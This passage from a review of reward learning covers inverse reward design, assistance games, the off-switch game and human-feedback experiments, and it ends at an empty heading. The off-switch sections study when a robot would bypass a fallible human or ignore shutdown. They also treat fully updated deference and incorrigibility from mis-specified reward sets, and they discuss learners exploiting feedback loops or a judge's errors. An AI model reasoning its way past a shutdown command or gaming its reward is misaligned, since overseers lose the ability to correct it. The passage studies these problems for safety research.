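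The method can make a robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they think it should ask its designer instead. They also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this assumption and requires only that the learner can apply Bayes' rule to the possible rewards.

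Inverse reward design can also free the far-sighted dog from the loop that kept it outside. The formula includes how the designer expected the learner to respond to the rewards. Suppose the trainer pictured a short-sighted dog, which would walk straight home. A far-sighted dog that knows this can infer that the trainer wanted it home, even though shuttling would earn more. If it wrongly assumes that the trainer pictured a far-sighted dog, it will infer that the trainer wanted it to shuttle.

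People find it easier to write a reward for one setting than for many, and inverse reward design can use rewards that each hold for a single setting. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reports a user study in which people set reward weights with sliders, either for one grid at a time or for all the grids together. Working one grid at a time took them significantly less time. A learner that combined these separate rewards as evidence lost significantly less true reward than one that took a joint reward function literally. Results also improved when the learner treated the joint reward functions as evidence.

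Testing such methods on real goals is hard because nobody can write down the true reward for comparison. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for simulated driving over four rounds. The researchers couldn't measure how far the results were from what the experts wanted, so they counted seven kinds of obvious failure, such as collisions and leaving the track.

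### Combining several kinds of feedback

If every signal is evidence about the same goal, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities:

P(all signals | r) = P(signal 1 | r) × P(signal 2 | r) × …

Each factor has its own options, grounding and β. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm balancing efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A hand-written reward function worked in two training scenes, but it left many candidate reward functions that produced bad behavior in two other scenes, including some that moved the arm too close to the person. After one improved path and one comparison, every remaining candidate produced correct movement in all four scenes.

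Some signals are more useful early and others later. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a learner that could choose what to ask for did best by requesting demonstrations first and then comparisons to settle the details. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. With only five signals, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one implies that the chosen path beats many others. Comparisons narrowed them most when signals were unlimited, since they can rank any two paths, even two with different starting points.

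The most useful kind of feedback also depends on the setting. When Larian and colleagues chose signals at random in a grid with lava, emergency stops worked better than comparisons between two paths. The stops came just before the robot entered lava, whereas two random paths seldom differed in how much lava they touched. An algorithm that first chose informative layouts and then chose signals within them did much better than random selection, and lost almost no reward in new layouts. But the algorithm was given the true reward and its simulated teacher made no mistakes, so people would probably do worse.

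Researchers have also tried training a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaging the models' outputs. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten tasks, including ratings, corrections and descriptions of groups of similar situations. Comparisons are the usual choice in RLHF, but other kinds often worked as well or better. Averaging had mixed results, doing as well as the best single kind in a simulated running task but no better than a typical one in a walking task.

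Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) applied the multiplication rule with neural networks in *MAVRL*. Their system learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, using a separate probability formula for each. The probability of a stop rises as the robot's mistakes accumulate, so the system also learns something when a person lets the robot continue. On a grid with a cliff, it scored 100, where 0 is random behavior and 100 is near-optimal. An average of separately trained models scored 55. Baur and colleagues attribute the gap to the separate models' different reward scales and to information that only joint inference can use.

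Part of the benefit came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind of feedback on control tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft. On the small grids, one informative kind often did better than a combination.

Combining feedback types also protected the learner against some errors in its human model. On two of the grids, the learner kept at least 90% of its performance when Baur and colleagues corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops without telling it, but only 38% to 50% when they corrupted demonstrations. All the feedback was simulated, and the researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

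Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the signals are independent once the goal is known. This assumption can fail when people choose which kind of signal to give. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it aside has also indicated that no nudge would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback *meta-choice*. In their simulations, a learner that took it into account inferred the goal more accurately, provided the simulated person chose sensibly. If the person chose at random, the learner did better by ignoring it.

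### Choosing for reward or choosing to inform

These formulas assume that the person picks whichever option represents the best behavior, without considering what the learner will conclude. That assumption is reasonable for someone pushing a robot arm away from a vase, but less so for a trainer. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) describes teachers who seem to give feedback as if the learner were responding to what they meant to communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) separately models a person who acts only for the objective and one who anticipates how the robot's beliefs will change.

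Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference between literal and pedagogic people with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. The robot watches a person walk to a goal. If grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who only wants to reach the goal, is equally likely to take either route. A *pedagogic* person always walks on the grass to teach the robot that it is allowed.

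Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one in three. If it assumes a pedagogic person, the probability falls to 0, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. Wrongly assuming a literal person leaves the robot less sure than it could be, while wrongly assuming a pedagogic person can make it certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

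Milli and Dragan prove that when a person and a robot share the same payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal does no worse than one that wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic. The robot that assumes a literal person does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person adapts to it. With a literal person, it does at least as well as a robot that assumes a pedagogic person, because its model is correct.

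They then used data from 60 people who had walked a character across colored tiles, some of which cost points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them, and they were more likely to visit several safe colors and loop over them. As the proof predicts, inference was worse when a pedagogic robot watched literal people than when a literal robot watched people who were teaching. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though that difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic robot used a leading model from cognitive science, with settings chosen to fit this same data.

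Milli and Dragan think the pedagogic robot did poorly because people vary in how much they teach, and their theory implies that this variation hurts it more. Estimating how pedagogic each person was didn't help. They suggest that designers might do better to make robots easier to teach than to give them more elaborate models of their teachers.

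## Acting while still unsure of the goal: assistance games

After three praises, the dog is 85% sure that its owner wants it in the house, and using the side gate has an expected value of 0.70. The dog can also stop at the gate and look back. It goes through and gains 1 if the owner waves it on, and stays on the path and loses nothing if the owner calls it back. If the owner answers correctly, looking back is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85, so it is better than going straight through as long as pausing reduces the value by less than 0.15.

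A learner can plan to revisit its conclusions about the goal only if it expects to learn more about the goal while it acts. Only some designs that treat feedback as evidence allow for this.

### One estimate or a running belief

*Reward modeling*, which Leike and colleagues set out as a research program in 2018, involves first fitting a reward model and then maximizing its output. In an *assistance game*, the machine acts on its belief about the goal while still revising that belief as it watches the person. Fern and colleagues studied problems of this kind in 2014, and in 2016 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described them as a game, which they called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

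A reward model could also output a measure of its uncertainty, but that alone would change little. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine unable to learn more about its reward function behaves the same whether it plans with a range of possible rewards or with their average. This is why the robot in inverse reward design could still walk into lava until its designers made it plan for the worst case. Uncertainty changes how an ordinary maximizer behaves once it has some way to learn more about its reward.

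Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give the formal definition. A human and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function:

r(s, aₕ, aₘ; θ)

Here aₕ and aₘ are the human's and the machine's actions, and θ is the goal. The game starts with θ and a state drawn from a known distribution. At each step both players act and receive the same reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The human's policy πₕ(aₕ | s, θ) can depend on the goal as well as the current state s. The machine never observes θ, so its policy πₘ(aₘ | h) depends only on the history h of states and actions so far. Together, the two policies should maximize the expected return from the shared reward.

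Praise adds nothing to this return. It is a human action that the machine uses only as evidence about θ. A machine that tricked someone into praising it would gain no reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games therefore remove an incentive to deceive that RLHF creates.

If the designer fixes the human's policy in advance, the machine has a one-player problem with hidden information, called a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The machine can plan from its current belief about θ instead of the whole history, because the belief contains everything in the history that bears on the goal. Planning still takes a great deal of computation, since the planner has to consider the beliefs that each possible course of events would produce.

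### The same block, read two ways

But people don't have a fixed policy, because how a person should convey a goal depends on how the machine will interpret their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out only 20% sure of this.

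Consider a robot that assumes a literal person, who builds without trying to teach. Such a person would always place the block at the side if they wanted A, and would be equally likely to choose the side or the top if they wanted B. If the person places the block at the side, the probability of A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person had put the third block on top, the robot would have been certain of B and added the last block at the side. So the person can't get shape A whatever they do. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one in three, even if it assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

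Now consider a robot that assumes the person expects a slightly unreliable literal robot. If the person wants B, placing the block on top is safer because it makes the goal unambiguous. With a moderate rate of mistakes, the literal robot would then complete B about 88% of the time, compared with 66% after a block at the side. A person who wants B should therefore choose the top, so a block at the side must mean A. This *pragmatic* robot places the last block at the side, and the person gets shape A.

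The person made the same move in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot interpreted it correctly. This convention leads to errors if the person doesn't know it. Suppose people want A 20% of the time and build literally. The pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, because half of those who want B happen to place their block at the side. The literal robot is wrong only 20% of the time.

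Milli and Dragan found this risk in assuming that the person is pedagogic. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block example, the person has a move that gets each shape. That control is useful to someone who has worked with the robot long enough to know what each move will do, but a newcomer may be better off with the literal robot.

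### Baking a pie for Alice

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) makes the general case for assistance. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is still at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three.

Suppose that the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each hour of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. The crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and Alice will be home in an hour. The robot's main options are:

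| Plan | Chance of the right pie | Ready after | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and bake now | 1/3 | 2 hours | 0.27 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then bake | 1 | 3 hours | 0.73 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then finish | 1 | 2 hours | 0.81 |

In the best plan, the robot starts work before it can ask Alice its question, expecting an answer later. A system that has to finish learning the reward before it acts can't plan this way, because it can't ask Alice anything once it starts acting.

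Assistance also affects which questions a machine asks. A robot that is trying to learn Alice's whole reward function might ask what color she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed, because her answers would tell it about her preferences. An assistant asks questions whose answers could change what it does. Here, asking about the filling raises the value of its best plan from 0.27 to 0.81, and asking about paint adds nothing. The assistant can wait to ask about Martians until a landing seems likely.

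An assistant can also learn from things people do for their own reasons. If Alice starts taking out flour and eggs, a robot assistant can infer that she is baking and fetch the mixing bowl. It can help with the pie she is making now, whereas a reward-modeling system could learn from a recording of her baking and help the next time.

Shah and colleagues showed that reward modeling is a special case of an assistance game. If the person only communicates, and finishes before the machine starts its task, then solving the game amounts to learning a reward and maximizing it.

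### What reward modeling has in its favor

Designers usually do more than one round of reward modeling. They train the system, collect feedback on its new behavior, refit the reward model and train again, as Christiano and colleagues did with simulated robots in 2017. People can use later rounds to teach a machine how to act when it is unsure. If they watch whole evenings in Alice's kitchen, they will probably prefer the robot that made the crust first and then asked about the filling. Designers can then fit a reward model to these choices and use it to train other robots to do the same.

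So reward modeling can produce the behavior in the pie example, but only if people see that behavior and reward it. In an assistance game, the robot behaves this way because it is trying to help while unsure what the person wants. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages language models from asking clarifying questions because it scores single replies. This criticism applies to a common way of using reward modeling, and designers could address it by having people judge whole conversations. More rounds of feedback would still not help Alice tonight if the robot has already baked the wrong pie.

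Reward modeling is also much easier. After training, the system can just run the policy it has learned. Solving an assistance game requires planning under uncertainty, which is intractable in general. It also requires a model that predicts how people will respond to whatever the machine does, while a reward model only has to predict how people will judge behavior they are shown.

Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student, recounts their history in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026). By 2022, RLHF had become the default, although it has no person acting alongside the machine and doesn't explicitly model uncertainty about preferences. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory either. Hadfield-Menell had seen more value in the theory, saying in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on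 AI safety research, that the main contribution of assistance games was a way to think about AI without presupposing "an obvious and measurable goal".

Deep learning creates another difficulty, because training selects a network that does well at the game, and the designer doesn't write beliefs into it. The network could learn habits that usually help people without representing any uncertainty about what they want. An assistance game specifies only what the network should achieve, so someone would still have to check how it does so.

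### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for keeping a machine unsure of its goal is about whether it will let people turn it off. An ordinary reward maximizer has a reason to prevent this, since it can't collect reward once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to a small game in 2016. A robot is considering a plan that has value U to a human, but the robot doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling the off switch if necessary, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to switch it off or let it go ahead.

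Suppose that the robot thinks the plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20, and that the human knows which. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, written Δ, is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its next best choice. If the human always decides correctly,

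Δ = the smaller of P(U > 0) × (average gain when U > 0) and P(U < 0) × (average loss when U < 0)

Waiting is better than switching off by 0.6 × 10 = 6 and better than acting by 0.4 × 20 = 8. Δ is the smaller of these, 6. Neither difference can be negative, so a robot facing such a human never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers the value of a decision.

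The argument depends on the robot treating the human's use of the switch as information. Suppose the switch instead shut the robot down at random half of the time, like a power cut. Waiting would then be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. In earlier work, Soares and colleagues tried to alter a robot's utility function so that it would accept being shut down. Their best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch working.

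### How long the deference lasts

Even with a perfect human, this reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. With a human who makes mistakes, it can disappear. The table uses the same payoffs and adds a human who makes the wrong decision one time in ten:

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, perfect human | Value of waiting, human wrong 10% of the time |
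|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Once the robot is more than about 95% sure of its plan, it expects to do better by bypassing the fallible human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of U will wait only for a perfectly rational human. They point out that people would sometimes want the robot to bypass the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

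Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that a machine which defers in order to learn will stop deferring when it has learned enough. Suppose that the robot starts at 0.6 and the human who is wrong one time in ten lets it carry out the same plan twice, without the robot observing the results. By Bayes' rule, its confidence rises to 0.93 and then to 0.99, at which point it stops waiting because a press of the switch could no longer change its decision. If the human then reached for the switch, the robot's confidence would fall only to 0.93. It would still expect the plan to be worth about 7.9 and would conclude that the human was making a mistake.

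One reply is that this does no harm if the confidence is justified, because a robot that is right 99% of the time makes fewer mistakes than a human who is right 90% of the time. Another is that people often know things about the situation that the machine doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew a person's utility function exactly could choose a disastrous action if it lacked some fact that the person had. Someone who can see a child behind a self-driving truck is worth deferring to, however accurate the truck's model of what people value. People's goals also change, so a machine that allows for this shouldn't stay certain indefinitely.

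All of these replies assume that the machine's model is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which the programmer has made an error in the set of reward functions that the machine considers, and the machine loses its incentive to follow shutdown commands as a result. It is then no longer *corrigible*, a term that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), following Soares and colleagues, uses for a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention".

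The off-switch game shows how such an error could work. Suppose the programmer forgot to include the possibility that the robot's plan is harmful. The robot then gives that possibility a probability of 0, and Bayes' rule can never raise it, because 0 multiplied by anything is 0. The robot will therefore attribute every press of the off switch to human error. This makes the argument for deference least reliable when the robot's model is wrong, which is when the designer most needs the off switch.

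Carey concludes that designers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, safety might depend on one small, verified module rather than on a complete and correct set of possible goals. Carey also finds problems with simple ways of doing this. A designer could instead keep the robot permanently unsure of the goal, but then it will keep interrupting people to ask questions they have already answered.

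The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows what they want. People often have to try things to find out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that helps a person choose repeatedly among options whose value the person is still learning. If the robot treats early choices as settled preferences, the person can do worse than they would without its help.

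### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person has a plan for a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help build the house. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block (counting air), and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. Each block that either player correctly places or removes adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

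Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained with PPO easily built houses when it could see the plan. When it couldn't, most of the blocks it tried early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, with some extra training on which blocks to place, got it to build 7.2% of the house. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own work might gain by stopping the person from building.

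The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating possible sequences of moves. Those simulations require information about what each move leads to and how good the result is. An assistant lacks this information because both depend on a person whose plan it can't observe. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the person's next action and the type of block that belongs in each position, for use in its simulations. The same network also suggests moves for the assistant and estimates future reward.

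Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with a simulated builder on houses the assistant had not seen in training. Alone, the builder completed 70.8% of the house with 200 actions, counting both placements and removals. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 79.8%, and the builder needed only 158 actions. The assistant built 27% of the house. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the simulations after training and let the network choose moves directly, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during use.

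The choice of simulated builder mattered too. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight human models with the recordings:

| Builder | Share of the house complete after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 95% |
| Reward maximizer, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 79% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 91% |

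The model that came closest to the Boltzmann assumption built far too fast and was the worst of the eight at predicting what people would do next. Pure imitation predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. A model that combined imitation with planning was nearly as accurate and built at a realistic pace, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. So a designer can model people well enough to help them without assuming they are Boltzmann-rational, at least in a task where recordings are easy to collect.

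In the main test, people built a house once for practice, then built the same house four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the human expert 4.0 and the imitating assistant 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would often remove the rest without an instruction or a rating.

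The study didn't compare AssistanceZero with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that standard RLHF doesn't account for a second player, and that people would find it hard to judge single moves, such as whether a step left was better than a step up. The imitating assistant represented the stage of language-model training before RLHF. It had learned from simulated building and only nine recorded sessions with an expert, so it was not a strong baseline. The results show that a machine can solve an assistance game with an enormous number of goals, but not whether AssistanceZero would do better than a well-built reward-modeling system.

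The researchers also knew the plan for every house during training, so they could calculate the true reward exactly, which wouldn't be possible in most real tasks. For language models, they propose replacing the plan with a written task description, having one model play the user, and having another judge at the end whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user. An assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user if the judge or the hidden tests caught it. But the judge would work much like a reward model, and an assistant trained hard enough might learn to exploit the judge's errors.

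### Guarantees for small games

Theorists have meanwhile looked for assistance games they can solve exactly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that for one class of games, the reasoning in the block example gives the best possible pair of strategies. Computing them takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. In these games, each goal has its own signal, an action the person can take without penalty, so there can't be more goals than human actions. The Minecraft game, with its 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, is far outside this class. The proof also assumes a perfectly rational person, and the tests used simulated block-building.

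*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and a machine could learn to cooperate over many short interactions. In each round, the person has a goal, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The machine sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start without a shared language, so the person's actions must be useful in themselves, and the machine must gradually learn what they mean.

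They give efficient algorithms with which the two players earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over a long enough run. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the guaranteed bound on the shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players have agreed on a code beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every such game, unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems that most theorists believe to be different, are the same.

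The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and many games could go much better. But the guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which rarely changes strategy so that the machine can keep up, and the machine to see the true reward after every round. A designer who has only a person's praise or criticism would have to decide how to turn that into a reward, which is the problem assistance games were supposed to avoid. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions with a single lasting goal, such as building a house, to future work.

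## What people mean when they reward and punish a learner

One way to decide how a machine should interpret praise and criticism is to find out what people mean by them. Ho and colleagues give the example of parents who hand their toddler candy for using the toilet for the first time. The parents may intend the candy as an incentive to use the toilet again, or as a message that using the toilet was right. They do the same thing in both cases, so nobody could tell from this one exchange which they meant. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which people would give different feedback depending on their intention.

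### The robot in the kitchen

For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It used Q-learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0.75, and the algorithm treated the person's reward like any other reward. Participants could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The researchers described these signals to participants as feedback and said they couldn't tell Sophie what to do.

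Many people used object rewards to tell Sophie what to do next anyway. Rewards meant as feedback would have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but eight participants each gave fewer than half of their object rewards for that object. Fifteen of the 18 participants also rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. She had done nothing with these objects that deserved a reward, so Thomaz and colleagues took such rewards as hints to use the object next. In interviews, many participants said they had used object rewards to point out what Sophie should work with.

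Q-learning can't use a reward as a hint about what to do next, because it applies each reward to the action just taken. If Sophie has just put down the spoon and the trainer rewards the bowl, meaning "now pick that up", the algorithm raises the value of putting down the spoon. It also didn't use the trainer's click on a particular object, which the researchers recorded only to study what people meant. All but one participant still taught Sophie the task.

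When the researchers let people give guidance through a separate channel, the right mouse button, Sophie learned in fewer actions and fewer attempts, and failed less often. In another version, Sophie looked at the objects it was considering before it acted. People then gave more guidance when Sophie had several equally good options and less when it had few. For this reason, *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, recommends that a learner show its trainer what it is about to do.

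The participants also favored praise. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive, and most people already leaned that way in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a human pupil, and some said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on criticism because Sophie showed no reaction to it. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that negative feedback is about both the past and what the trainer wants to happen next. If so, a reward maximizer is wrong to treat −0.5 as simply the opposite of +0.5.

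People changed how they taught as they learned how Sophie worked. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to drop off. Participants explained that they had realized their feedback was helping, even though Sophie didn't respond to it at once. Many also stopped giving object rewards after noticing that these had no special effect.

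This was a small study, and its participants knew more about machine learning than most people do. It shows that people can use a single reward button to give hints, encouragement and judgments. It was not designed to test whether they intended the judgments as incentives or as messages.

### A loop that pays

Ho and colleagues designed such a test around positive cycles, which are loops that a reward maximizer can repeat for a net gain. In their path-and-garden task, a virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. It should go up two tiles and then right two tiles to reach the house, avoiding the four garden tiles at the bottom right.

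Suppose the dog goes up twice and right once, then turns down through the garden and returns to the start. A trainer who praises every correct move and scolds every incorrect one will praise the three steps along the path, scold the two steps down through the garden, and praise the dog for leaving the garden. If praise is worth 0.5 and scolding −0.5, the feedback for the whole loop adds up to +1. The trainer has to avoid a positive total only if the feedback is meant as an incentive rather than a message.

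In 2015, Ho and colleagues showed 39 online participants 24 dogs of different colors. Each dog took one step, and together the steps covered every possible move on the grid. Participants responded to each step on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Responses to the steps around the loop added up to a positive total for 36 of the 39 people, and the average total was +1.20.

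These people might not have realized that a dog would enjoy the loop they had set up. A trainer who marks each step as correct or incorrect would give the dog two scoldings and then four praises each time around the loop. The researchers asked whether a dog would prefer that sequence to nothing at all, and 35 of the 39 people said it would. In their 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues used each person's own answers about what dogs like to decide whether a loop was worthwhile. By this measure too, 36 of the 39 had created at least one worthwhile loop.

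Another worry was that the slider mixed treats and shocks, which look like incentives, with praise and scolding, which look like messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new participants. Half used a scale with only physical consequences, such as a tap, a rub or a biscuit, and half used one with only degrees of praise and scolding. The type of scale made almost no difference, with 36 of 40 people in the physical group creating a positive cycle and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

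### What happens as the dog improves

Real trainers work with the same dog from one step to the next. In two further experiments, participants trained a single dog over several "days", each of which was one attempt at the task. The researchers scripted the dog's behavior so that it improved whatever the trainer did, though participants in the first of these experiments generally believed it was responding to them. After performing perfectly for some days, the dog walked around the loop.

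| Experiment | People | What the dog had done before the loop | Average total around the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate dogs | 39 | Nothing, since each dog took only one step | +1.20 |
| One dog for 8 days | 37 | Improved, then performed perfectly for 2 days | +0.67 |
| One dog for 13 days | 41 | Improved, then performed perfectly for 7 days | +0.19 |

In the eight-day experiment, 24 of the 37 people still gave a positive total. In the longer one, the average of +0.19 was no longer distinguishable from zero. People had gradually reduced their praise for correct steps, as professional animal trainers do. But after seven perfect days, they still gave a correct step along the path an average of about 0.43, a little less than ordinary praise.

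The decline in praise weakens the case that people ignore incentives, since by the end the loop earned the dog almost no net reward on average. Ho and colleagues reply that anyone who wanted to remove the loop could easily have praised less or scolded more until the total was clearly negative. A reward maximizer also can't rely on the same decline, because the trainers reduced their praise for a dog that was programmed to perform perfectly for seven days, and a dog exploiting the loop would not have done that.

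The decline also doesn't fit the simplest account of feedback as a message, in which praise means only "correct". On that account, a step would deserve the same praise on the twelfth day as on the second. Participants tracked the dog's ability closely, and in the eight-day experiment their ratings of it had an average correlation of 0.95 with the ability the researchers had programmed. They seem to have taken that ability into account when giving feedback, which agrees with the finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that feedback on a step depends on how the learner behaved before.

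### Correct steps and permitted places

The experiment with 24 dogs also showed that people don't all send the same message. Ho and colleagues used a clustering method to group participants with similar patterns of feedback. Their 2015 analysis produced two large groups of 17 people each and a mixed group of five. When they analyzed the same data for the 2019 paper with a different measure of similarity, the large groups had 15 and 16 people. In both analyses, each large group contained somewhat under half of the participants.

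One group did roughly what the message account predicts, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. The other group rewarded the dog for being in a permitted place, praising any step onto a path tile even if the dog was walking away from the house. Most of them had written beforehand that the dog should go to the house, so they had not simply misunderstood the task. Perhaps they wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later, or expected the dog to recognize path and garden as two kinds of ground. In the 2015 analysis, only one of the 39 people gave feedback that looked like incentives for a reward maximizer.

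A machine that treats feedback as messages can still misread them. A trainer who rewards permitted places would praise the dog on the three tiles for stepping either forward or back from tile 2. Advise or TAMER would treat both steps as good and would have little reason to choose the one that leads home. To learn from such a trainer, the dog would have to work out that praise meant "you may walk here", and then use the reward at the door to find out where to go.

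### Six learners that respond

In the experiments so far, the dog's behavior never depended on the feedback, but people might set better incentives once they could see the dog exploiting them. Ho and colleagues tested this in three studies of 180 people each. Each participant trained one of their six learning programs, four of which maximized reward and two of which inferred the target policy. Training lasted ten days, and each day ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps. The shortest route took four steps.

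The first study used a dog that made a random move 20% of the time. Random moves help a program explore but make it harder for a trainer to see what it has learned, so the dog in the second study never made any. The third study replaced the dog with a virtual four-year-old called Alex, who had mud on his shoes. Participants had to use only praise and scolding to teach him to walk to the bathroom across the wooden floor instead of the white carpet.

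In the first study, only the programs that inferred a policy learned the whole task from people, and in the other two studies people had significantly more success teaching those programs. The reward maximizers typically went back and forth on the path, collecting praise instead of finishing. The better a program was at maximizing reward, the harder it generally was to teach. Programs that planned ahead with a map of the grid did worse than programs that learned by trial and error, because the trial-and-error learners sometimes settled into the correct route before they discovered a loop.

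The researchers also compared how much reward people gave for the steps leading up to the goal:

| Learner | Rewards for steps along the way |
|---|---|
| Dog with random moves | No difference between reward maximizers and inferring programs, but maximizers that planned got more than those that learned by trial and error |
| Dog without random moves | Reward maximizers got slightly more for the later steps |
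| Child with random moves | No detectable difference |

So people didn't cut the rewards that the learners were exploiting. If anything, they sometimes gave more to the learners that exploited them best.

### Could people have meant incentives and set them badly?

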